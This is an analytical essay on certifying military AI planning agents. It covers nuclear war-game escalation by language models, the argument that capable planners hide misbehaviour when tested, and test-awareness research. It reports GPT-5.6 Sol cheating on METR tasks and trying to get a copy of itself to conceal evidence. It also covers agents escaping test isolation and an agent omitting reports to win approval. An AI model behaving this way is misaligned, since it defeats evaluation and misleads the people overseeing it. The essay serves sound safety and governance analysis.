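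Panda and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that war games exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but this matters less for certification, because the certifier wants to know how the model behaves.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this explanation is correct, newer models may share the tendency unless developers correct for it. Payne thinks that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained by default, but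 that enough pressure could overcome the restraint. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. Without those details, an outside certifier would also struggle to predict whether the next version would behave the same way.

### Could a war game support a certificate?

The published games are far too small to show that a model is safe. Payne himself says that 21 games can't give robust statistical confidence in all of his findings. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, never started a full nuclear war in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. That sounds reassuring. But if the appearances were independent, which is generous, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would still be about 19 per cent, or nearly one appearance in five. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few runs, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

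The games also test something quite different from the product a headquarters would buy. The models in Payne's study played national leaders, while the force-allocation agent proposes moves to a commander. Payne's models didn't have to query a logistics database or detect that a readiness report was out of date. Payne acknowledged the gap between his scenarios and real use, telling Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. That makes the results relevant to planning agents, but certifying an agent would require testing it in the role it will fill.

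A larger test would also need a better way to score plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that benchmarks designed for commercial uses are poorly suited to military planning, because a planning problem rarely has a single correct answer. Two good staffs can disagree about where to send an engineer battalion. If plans are scored by simulated battle, the outcome may depend as much on the simulator's assumptions as on the plan.

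*WARBENCH* (2026) notes that evaluations of military language models mostly measure tactical success, and that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can favour wars of attrition. An agent scored this way could do well by proposing attacks that no lawful commander would approve. Testers would need to score compliance with the law separately, so that winning the simulated battle could not cancel out a violation.

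The existing studies are better at disproving broad claims, since one well-documented counterexample is enough to reject the claim that a model always behaves with restraint in a crisis. Richard and colleagues think test evidence can still support narrower claims about an agent in a defined role. A certifier who has read Payne's results should at least ask whether the supplier tested the agent under time pressure, since most military planning has a deadline.

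## Can a capable long-horizon planner be tested safely at all?

More test runs help only if the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) argued that the most capable planning agents would not. It said that testing was unlikely to reveal the danger of such agents, and that governments should forbid developers to build them. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

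They were writing about the loss of human control over AI and, in the extreme case, human extinction, not about military staff software. But the agents they describe plan towards a goal over a long period, as a force-allocation agent does. If they are right, then above some level of capability a certifier can't treat even a perfect test score as evidence that an agent is safe.

### The argument, step by step

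Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable agent of this kind picks whichever available plan serves its goal best.
2. People can get in the way of that goal by withholding the agent's reward, changing its instructions or shutting it down. A plan that stops them from interfering therefore serves the goal better, if the agent can carry it out.
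3. An agent capable enough to do that can probably also recognise a test.
4. In a test that it recognises, the agent's best plan is to behave well, because people will release it only if it passes.
5. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape their control, it may succeed.

A test is uninformative if the agent recognizes that it is being tested, and a test that leaves the agent free to act is dangerous. The article's press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024), makes the same point about safety testing in general.

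Most of the dispute is about the second step. It builds on Cohen's earlier work on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. Cohen listed his assumptions in a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast. He assumed that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information whenever the benefit justifies the effort. He also assumed that it doesn't rule out in advance that it could get high reward by tampering with the process that delivers the reward, that experimenting with that process doesn't take many resources, and that the agent has some way to take control. After it takes control, its main incentive is to make an interruption less likely. Because the chance of an interruption never falls to zero, the agent always has a use for more resources.

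A much milder version could happen in a headquarters. If the force-allocation agent's reward were the commander's approval, it could increase its reward by making better proposals or by leaving out reports that might lead the commander to reject them. A badly chosen reward could lead the agent to omit those reports even without any hostility towards the commander.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but he claims that nobody yet knows how to build a very capable one and be sure it will be harmless.

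### The ban and the production controls

The proposed ban covers long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and production controls, so that regulators can monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such an agent unlawfully. Controlling these resources makes sense if nobody can safely inspect the finished agent.

Regulators would list the dangerous capabilities, estimate the computing power and type of training needed to produce them, and refuse permission for systems above that level. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the ban once researchers had a valid way to test the rest. He accepts that the rule would ban some harmless systems. In 2024 he and his co-authors did not believe any existing system was this dangerous, and thought it very difficult to predict when one would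 be.

Nobody knows how much computation can go into training a system before it is no longer safe to exempt. Cohen suggested in the interview that the threshold might be "10 to the 20 something" operations, then said it might be 10 to the 30-something. Those figures could be ten orders of magnitude apart.

### Do the premises fit today's agents?

A language model is only partly trained to maximise reward. Its developer first trains it to predict human text, then uses reinforcement learning to make it more useful. In 2024 Cohen called such a model an "unholy hybrid", technically a reinforcement learner but not a strong one, because most of its ability came from imitation. He considers imitation much safer than reinforcement learning, since a perfect imitation of a person would pursue a goal about as competently as that person would.

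This description is less accurate than it was, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and use tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model came to reason about the assessment itself purely through reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities.

A fielded model still differs from the agent in the argument because it usually receives no reward. The developer gives rewards during training and then fixes the model's internal numbers, so a headquarters has no reward supply for the agent to seize. Cohen and colleagues would answer that any long-term planner has a reason to protect its goal, whether or not it receives a reward. But today's agents probably do not hold a goal firmly enough to do so. The goal drift that Richard and colleagues describe makes them unreliable planners,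 but also unlike the single-minded agent in the argument.

Today's models do sometimes tamper with the process that scores them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

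| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Using them, a regulator who set the proposed ban's limit at 100 hours could not have said whether this model was above it.

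Cheating on a coding task is much less serious than taking humans out of the loop. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. But if later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, and an ordinary evaluation before release could not determine whether they had. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

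### How well can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

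The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

A score of 0.89 is well short of what an agent would need to fool testers reliably. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it believes a situation is real, and mistakes one test in five for real use. A score of 0.89 implies about that error rate, under common statistical assumptions, if the agent mistakes real use for a test equally often. Testers would then have about a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988). This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a single giveaway, such as an invented country that appears in every scenario, could let the agent recognise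 all 20 runs as tests. A more cautious agent could also wait until it was nearly certain that a situation was real before misbehaving.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness shifted its safety-related behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test. In about 9 per cent of transcripts from one safety evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. It may have recognised the test more often, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

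Testers have already had trouble getting informative results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the models in Payne's war games treated the crises as games, they may have escalated more readily than they would in a real one.

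### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluations, in which agents reached real outside systems. The incidents involved cyber capabilities, but Richard and colleagues see them as symptoms of a wider problem, which is that even the developers have not worked out how to evaluate frontier models, and testing is still largely ad hoc and draws little on standards or engineering principles.

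An agent that keeps pursuing its task could get out of a badly isolated test site and do harm, even if it isn't planning to escape human control. Tests could therefore become dangerous well before agents are as capable as those Cohen and colleagues describe. Because isolation can fail, someone must also monitor what leaves the site during the test, ideally someone who doesn't depend on the test finishing on time.

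Testers also have to choose between realism and isolation. An agent is less likely to recognise a test that uses live data and real connections, but it could also do damage through those connections. For a planning agent, testers could replay last month's readiness reports inside a sealed network. The reports would look real, but they would not reflect the agent's decisions. If the agent moved a battalion on Monday, Tuesday's report would still show the battalion in its old position.

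### Do these findings apply to a headquarters?

All of these measurements and incidents involve models built for the civilian market, mostly in chat, coding or cyber tests. Armed forces are buying agents built on the same kind of commercial model, so those agents can probably also recognise a test. They may do so at quite different rates, because a theatre headquarters' message traffic looks little like a coding session.

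A military exercise could make it easier for an agent to recognize that it is being tested. Staffs commonly label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and an agent can read the label. Removing the label would make the test more convincing to the agent, but could lead an officer outside the exercise to act on a report of a fictional invasion as if it were real.

The opposite mistake worries me less in an office than it would in a war, but it is just as possible.

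A sudden request to plan a campaign may resemble the war games in a model's training text more than any real session. An agent could therefore mistake a real crisis for an exercise and recommend risks it would otherwise avoid. Li and colleagues' records come from chat and coding, so they can't show how often this would happen.

### Possible ways round the dilemma

Testing weaker models avoids the danger, but Cohen doubts that the results would carry over to stronger ones. A method could work for years, and have hundreds of papers supporting it, then fail on the first agent that recognises the test. This is a good reason not to extrapolate, but a weaker objection to testing the agents that armed forces are buying now, since a test can still be informative about an agent that often fails to recognise it. However, the result applies only to that agent, and the Pentagon wants new models available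 to users within 30 days of release.

Testers could also inspect the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and its behaviour moved closer to what it would do in real use. A tester could run each scenario with and without this change and compare the plans. However, an apparent signal of test awareness may only reflect the format of the prompt, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which a military customer may not have.

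Developers could limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that long-term planning is a particularly dangerous ability because any AI plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never starts a plan whose benefits come after that point, so people can oversee it more easily. But a headquarters agent with a two-day horizon would have no reason to send engineers to start a bridge that a brigade needs on the fifth day.

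Cohen has proposed a different restriction, in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the reward it receives during that session. Opening the door ends the session, so the agent gains no reward from influencing the world outside. This could suit a staff that wants a few campaign options to take away and study, but not force allocation, which needs a constant flow of reports. It would also be hard to apply to a language model, because ending the session doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to pursue only rewards within it.

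### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating agents by what they do instead of by how much computing power went into training them. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, points out that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation during use, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover. That computation is also hard to count, because agents can work in parallel, save results for later and learn as they go.

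His simplest rule limits the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of *T*. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would stop or consult a person when it reached the limit.

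This partly avoids the dilemma, because the limit restricts how much an agent can do before someone checks it, whether or not it was honest in the test. The evidence for raising the limit is less secure. Twenty permitted actions allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten, so experience can cover only a tiny fraction of them. An agent that behaves well for 99 steps may also be waiting to misbehave on the hundredth. Osogami himself warns that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date.

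The result also depends on which actions count. Osogami suggests counting those with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, and ignoring internal reasoning. If database queries count, the force-allocation agent may reach its limit before it finishes reading the readiness reports. If they don't, it could plan for a week and then send a disastrous order, which would count as only one action.

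Osogami assumes that each permitted action is harmless on its own in normal conditions. That is a poor assumition in war, where a single order can leave the main effort without its screening force. A military version would need strict limits on what each order can do, as well as on the number of orders.

He extends the rule to groups of agents by counting their joint actions, but admits he has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. This gap is serious because hundreds of agents could each stay within their own limit and still do a great deal together. He also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down, but admits that reliable halting is an open problem. Given how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, a headquarters would do better to keep the count in separate software that the agent cannot change.

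## Which safety claims can be certified, and for how long?

Current tests can support narrow claims about a planning agent, for example that it never proposes moving a unit that isn't on an approved list, but they can't support the broader claim that it is safe. Safety engineers justify claims about a system in an assurance case, which has three parts. The claims are statements that must be true of the system for a particular use. The evidence is what testers and engineers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence, gathered under test conditions, also applies to the system in service.

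Richard and colleagues consider the argument connecting the evidence to the claim the weak part when the system is an agent. Suppose a programme claims that the force-allocation agent respects fuel limits, and its evidence is 300 simulated runs without a violation. The argument is that the headquarters will use the same agent, with similar data, in similar situations. A month later the agent has new notes and a different depot database, and the campaign is unlike anything in the simulator, so the 300 runs are weak evidence about the agent now in use. An official who checks only that the tests took place and met the criteria would miss this.

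*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an agent's safety case should record what authority people have delegated to the agent, which evidence AI tools produced, which assumptions have changed, what remains unknown, and which events would invalidate the case.

Engineers also list defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. "The simulator's roads never flood" is a defeater for a claim about a theatre with a rainy season. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defeater is and the reason for dismissing any of them, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. It also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) acknowledges, in the list of defeaters for its worked safety case, that the case's target of 1 in 10,000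 has no derivation.

Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that an assurance case for an agent could include. Three are about what the agent does, three about how its behaviour changes, and four about groups of agents. Many of the supporting methods come from preprints, and nobody has publicly validated them in military command and control.

### A stated job, a checkable path and enforced rules

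The most basic claim is that people can trust the agent to do one stated job under stated conditions, together called its mission envelope. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the weather, road types and speeds in which a car may drive itself, list what it must be able to do there, and sample test scenarios from that range. Testers of the force-allocation agent could declare the theatre, unit types, data sources and permitted actions, then report how much of that range they had covered. But a war is much harder to describe in advance than a road network, and an enemy will try to push the agent into conditions outside the declared range.

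Another claim is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the result looks acceptable. One method is to write rules about the order of events, such as requiring the agent to read a unit's fuel record within the six hours before it proposes moving that unit. A program can check the logs however the agent words its proposal, so the rule still works if the model changes. But someone has to define the events first, and such rules catch skipped steps better than poor judgement. When there is no correct answer to compare with, testers can compare pairs of trajectories, but this shows only which is better.

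Engineers can give much firmer support to the claim that separate software checks consequential actions before they take effect. They write the rules in a precise language, and a checker applies them before the model's output becomes a tool call. In some designs, engineers prove before deployment that the policy has the properties they want, so the checker only has to make a quick comparison during use.

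For example, a rule could block any proposal to move a screening unit within six hours of the main effort's attack. This would prevent the mistake in Richard and colleagues' example, where an agent leaves the main effort exposed. But the checker can apply the rule only if the database records which units are screening and when the attack begins. If an officer gave a battalion its screening task by radio and nobody entered it in the database, the checker would allow the move. Engineers also can't write a rule for "support the main effort sensibly", because a mission goal in ordinary language isn't specific enough for them to prove.

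If a fixed rule can't guarantee a behaviour, a contract can set a minimum probability for it. A programme might require the agent to cite a source for every fuel figure in at least 99 per cent of runs, and testers would then have to run the agent enough times to support that number.

### Can another AI mark the tests?

Reading hundreds of trajectories is slow, so developers often ask a language model to grade them against written criteria. Richard and colleagues think such AI judges suit exploration and sorting better than certification, and the evidence mostly supports this view.

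*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 AI judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories from web agents. The best judge had a precision of about 70 per cent, so about three in ten of the runs it marked as successful had failed. One smaller judge was right only about 7 per cent of the time when it reported that an agent had caused unintended side effects. Rule-based checks had a precision of about 84 per cent, but they missed 44 per cent of the successful runs. The judges used models that are now old.

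Newer models are better judges, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) still found "substantial noise" when they marked research and coding tasks. Taking a majority vote of several judgements helped, with diminishing returns. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes some typical mistakes. Judges may prefer a longer trajectory whether or not the extra steps add anything, and they may fail to notice that an agent called a tool that doesn't exist or gave a real tool the wrong values. In a headquarters, a judge could miss that the agent had looked up the wrong battalion's fuel state.

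Some AI judges' verdicts depend little on the criteria they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each criterion for judging health conversations, which should have reversed the verdicts too, but only 17 per cent reversed for one set of answers and 32 per cent for another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though probably not enough to explain such low figures. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that benchmarks for agent safety commonly assume that the judge's verdict is reliable.

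An agent can also influence its judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

The best evidence for AI judges comes from *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), in which three psychologists and an AI judge scored the same 100 trajectories. With fixed criteria, the judge matched the human score exactly on 91.8 per cent of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full marks where people had given half, so in a safety test it would tend to rate agents as safer than people would.

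Bad plans that a judge misses also weaken the statistics. If the judge catches only a share *s* of bad plans, *n* runs with no reported failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*ns*) instead of 3/*n*. If it catches half of them, 3,000 such runs give a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate *s* by planting known mistakes, and should do the same for human reviewers.

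### How much variation is normal?

A certifier can also ask for a measurement of how much an agent's results vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times. An agent that succeeded in a share *p* of its runs scored (2*p* − 1)² for that task, and they averaged the scores over all tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is consistent, so a certifier has to read this score alongside the success rate. Five runs are also too few for a certificate, because an agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0 but would get 0.2 on average.

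The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency stayed low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The tasks were general research and customer service, and each was tested with only one agent design, so a planning agent could do better or worse.

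Only some of this variation matters for a planning agent. Which brigade gets the engineers matters much more than whether the agent reads the fuel records before the repair records. A certificate should limit variation in the moves the agent proposes, not in its wording or the order of its queries. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the requirement should be stricter for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it should not act alone.

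### Detecting, explaining and correcting drift

Once testers know the normal range of an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order, a monitor can compare recent behaviour with that range. Some monitors continually update the range from recent behaviour. They detect sudden changes quickly but can miss a slow decline, because each week's slightly worse behaviour becomes part of the normal range, so the headquarters also needs a fixed baseline.

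Explaining why an agent's behaviour changed is harder, because logs show which notes and tools it used on the way to a proposal but not which of them caused the change. Testers can replay a recorded run with the saved responses from every database, then alter one note in the agent's memory and see whether the proposal changes. Doing this for a real headquarters would require a record of where each note came from, which few systems keep. Even when testers find the cause, they must still judge whether the change was justified.

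Correcting the agent means fixing both a false note and anything derived from it. Suppose the agent has recorded that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes when the real limit is 40. By the time anyone notices, it may have written a summary saying the eastern route is open to heavy vehicles and passed this to another agent. Testers could plant a false note, let it spread for ten simulated days, correct it, and measure how long proposals continue to rely on it. The agent can keep making bad proposals until every copy is corrected, so this time must be short enough for the pace of the operation.

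### Groups of agents

The four claims about groups need tests of the whole assembly:

| Claim | How testers could support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have measured how the group differs from its members, and can explain why | Run the same scenarios with the agents organised in different ways, and attack the group as a whole | There are too many combinations to test, and no public standard for attacking groups |
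| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Alter messages and record which distortions spread | Ordinary language allows endless variations |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source and know how errors spread | Plant errors at handovers, using a published list of 14 failure modes | Checks at handovers catch malformed messages, but not well-formed false ones |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitor 12 measures of stability, including tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the alarm levels |

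Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the software framework that coordinates the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A contractor who replaces that framework should therefore expect new tests, even if every model stays the same. Agents built on the same model may also fail together for the same reason, and testing a single agent cannot detect this. Buying from more than one supplier reduces this risk.

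### How a certificate expires

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any declared change, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision officials must make repeatedly. They suggest several ways to decide when to make it again.

One way to measure how far an agent's accumulated memory has changed its behaviour is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as the certifier approved it, with the same model, settings and starting memory. The headquarters regularly replays a sample of live inputs to the copy and compares its proposals with those of the working agent. Some difference is welcome, because the working agent has learned about the campaign. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both make. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the buyer also needs a contract that keeps the approved version available, or the frozen copy will be lost when the supplier retires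 that version.

The results can trigger re-approval, an idea that Richard and colleagues model on aviation and nuclear power. If the agent's behaviour moves beyond an agreed limit, the agent needs approval again, even if nobody has changed its software.

Other changes are predictable, and a certifier can approve them in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices through change control plans, which cover a limited range of modifications. A plan for the force-allocation agent might let the headquarters load a corrected bridge database after a short set of tests. The plan should probably not cover a new model, since most of the evidence comes from the old one. If the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, someone has to be ready to repeat the main tests within that time.

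Adding an agent to a group should always reopen the group's approval. Richard and colleagues take this rule from Reid and colleagues (2025), who wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

All of these methods need a limit on how much change is acceptable, but no one has validated such a threshold, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also found no established consensus on how often to re-test a model in use, and asked the Pentagon to study the question. For now, any expiry date is a judgement, and whoever sets one should explain it.

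### An assurance case for the force-allocation agent

Suppose a theatre headquarters wants the agent to draft moves for 60 engineer and supply units, while a staff officer writes every order. The overall claim is that this version of the agent is acceptable for that job, in that theatre, for 30 days. The figures and posts in this example are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Number | Remaining uncertainty | Owner |
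|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can propose moves only for the listed units, and can't send orders | Engineers review the checker's code and try to get round it | 2,000 forbidden actions, all blocked | Someone may list the wrong unit | Director of logistics |
| In any three days, the chance of a seriously harmful proposal is at most 1 in 100 | Experts read every trajectory from a set of simulated campaigns | 335 clean runs | The real campaign may differ from the simulated ones | Programme manager |
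| In the same situation, the agent nearly always gives priority to the same units | Testers repeat 40 reference scenarios 20 times each | At least 18 of 20 runs agree in every scenario, and 95 per cent overall | Other situations may produce more variation | Director of plans |
| The headquarters will notice a large change in behaviour | Staff compare the agent with a frozen copy every week | Suspend the agent if 11 or more of 50 proposals differ | Small changes may go unnoticed | Chief of staff |

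The testers must define "seriously harmful" before they start, for example as a proposal that would leave a brigade without fuel or ammunition for a day. If reviewers spotted every such proposal, 300 clean runs would be enough to bound the rate at 1 in 100. To check the reviewers, the testers plant mistakes in 100 other trajectories, and the reviewers find 95. The testers can then be 95 per cent confident that reviewers catch at least about 90 per cent of mistakes like the planted ones, so they need about 335 clean runs instead of 300. Since either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent rather than 95.

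The 30-day limit comes from the agent's memory. Each test run covers three simulated days and starts from a separate memory, which the agent has built up over as much as a month of simulated campaigning. The testers have no evidence about older memories, so after 30 days the headquarters must reset the memory to a checked state or pay for more tests. If three simulated days take two hours, 20 simulators could build the memories and complete the runs in about eight and a half days. Reviewing the results would take longer. If two reviewers each spend an hour reading every trajectory, the work takes 670 hours, or more than three weeks for a team of five.

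The bound is still fairly weak. Over the ten three-day periods in a month, an agent that only just met it would have almost a 10 per cent chance of making at least one seriously harmful proposal (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). According to Rabanser and colleagues, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No test programme for a planning agent could come close to demonstrating so low a rate. A more useful comparison would be with the human staff. If experienced planners make a seriously harmful proposal in 3 per cent of the same scenarios, a rate of 1 per cent is easy to defend.

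The figure for variation is also less precise than it looks. If 18 of 20 runs of a scenario agree, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The director of plans could ask for more runs in the scenarios that matter most.

The weekly comparison depends on the same measurements. If each run gives the usual answer 95 per cent of the time, two runs will disagree by chance about 10 per cent of the time, or in about five of 50 comparisons. An alarm set at eleven or more disagreements would go off in only about 1 per cent of weeks if the agent's behaviour had not changed. If the true rate of disagreement rose to 30 per cent, the alarm would go off within a week 92 per cent of the time. If it rose only to 20 per cent, the chance would be 42 per cent. A lower limit would catch more of these changes but would also suspend the agent more often when nothing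 had changed. The test can show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not that a change of this size is dangerous.

The programme then has to explain in writing why the test results should hold at the headquarters. That argument assumes that the simulated theatre resembles the real one, that the model, tools and data sources are the ones tested, that the agent still works alone and only drafts, and that nobody is feeding it false reports. If any of these stops being true, the certificate lapses before its 30 days are up. The assumption about false reports is hard to defend in a war, so the programme lists it as an open defeater (an unresolved reason to doubt the argument) and makes the theatre's cyber-security chief responsible for it. The programme does not count the staff officer's review of each proposal as a safeguard, because none of these tests measured how often that officer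 would catch a bad one.

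## Does a human approver make up for missing certification?

Human approvers make up for missing certification only to the extent that they catch bad proposals, and armed forces have published almost nothing about how often they do. Officials still rely on them. The Pentagon says commanders stay in charge of every decision that Agent Network informs, which fits its rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment". An agent that only advises also needs fewer approvals and less safety analysis than one that acts.

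A human approver may partly make up for missing certification, since an officer who knows the theatre could reject a plan for reasons nobody wrote into the software. But the officer is then working as a safety device, and engineers normally test a safety device before relying on it.

### What supervision needs

The eighth assumption that Richard and colleagues found behind standard test methods is that a human operator can keep the system under control. They describe several conditions for this, and a force-allocation agent puts all of them under strain:

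- **An accurate picture of the system.** The officer must know what the agent is doing and where it is likely to fail. The agent's memory keeps changing, so what the officer learned in training goes out of date.
- **Authority to intervene.** When a commander gives an agent a broad goal, it is often unclear which of its steps an officer may veto.
- **Time to act.** The agent produces most proposals when many units change status at once, which is also when the staff are busiest.
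- **A manageable load.** The agent's output determines how many proposals each officer must review, whatever the size of the staff.

Richard and colleagues identify this problem but don't assess how well supervision works. Assessing this would require experiments with people and a reliable measure of the agent's own performance. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether an officer trusts the agent too much or too little.

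Checking only the final proposal may not be enough either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers of outputs miss many errors, so people must supervise agents while they run. In a headquarters, this supervision would take even more of the officers' time.

### Do soldiers follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The best recent evidence on military subjects comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were tested in May 2025, and the civilians had done the same task in 2022.

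Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI knowledge. That is encouraging for the Army, but the cadets' training may not explain the whole gap, since the surveys were three years apart.

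The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of easy rounds, about the same as civilians. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection. They analysed close to the total number of rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when they read that testing was still under way, even though the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. Civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it usually would be in ordinary life. But a certificate could also make officers check less, so a buyer can't treat the certificate and the officer as two independent safeguards.

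Civilian participants did much worse in a harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember the symbol on one of them. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

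| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't model real military procedure. Still, the two studies' results probably differ partly because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while the drone participants had only their memory. A staff officer who reads that a battalion has fuel for two days is in much the same position as the drone participants, unless there is time to check the fuel database.

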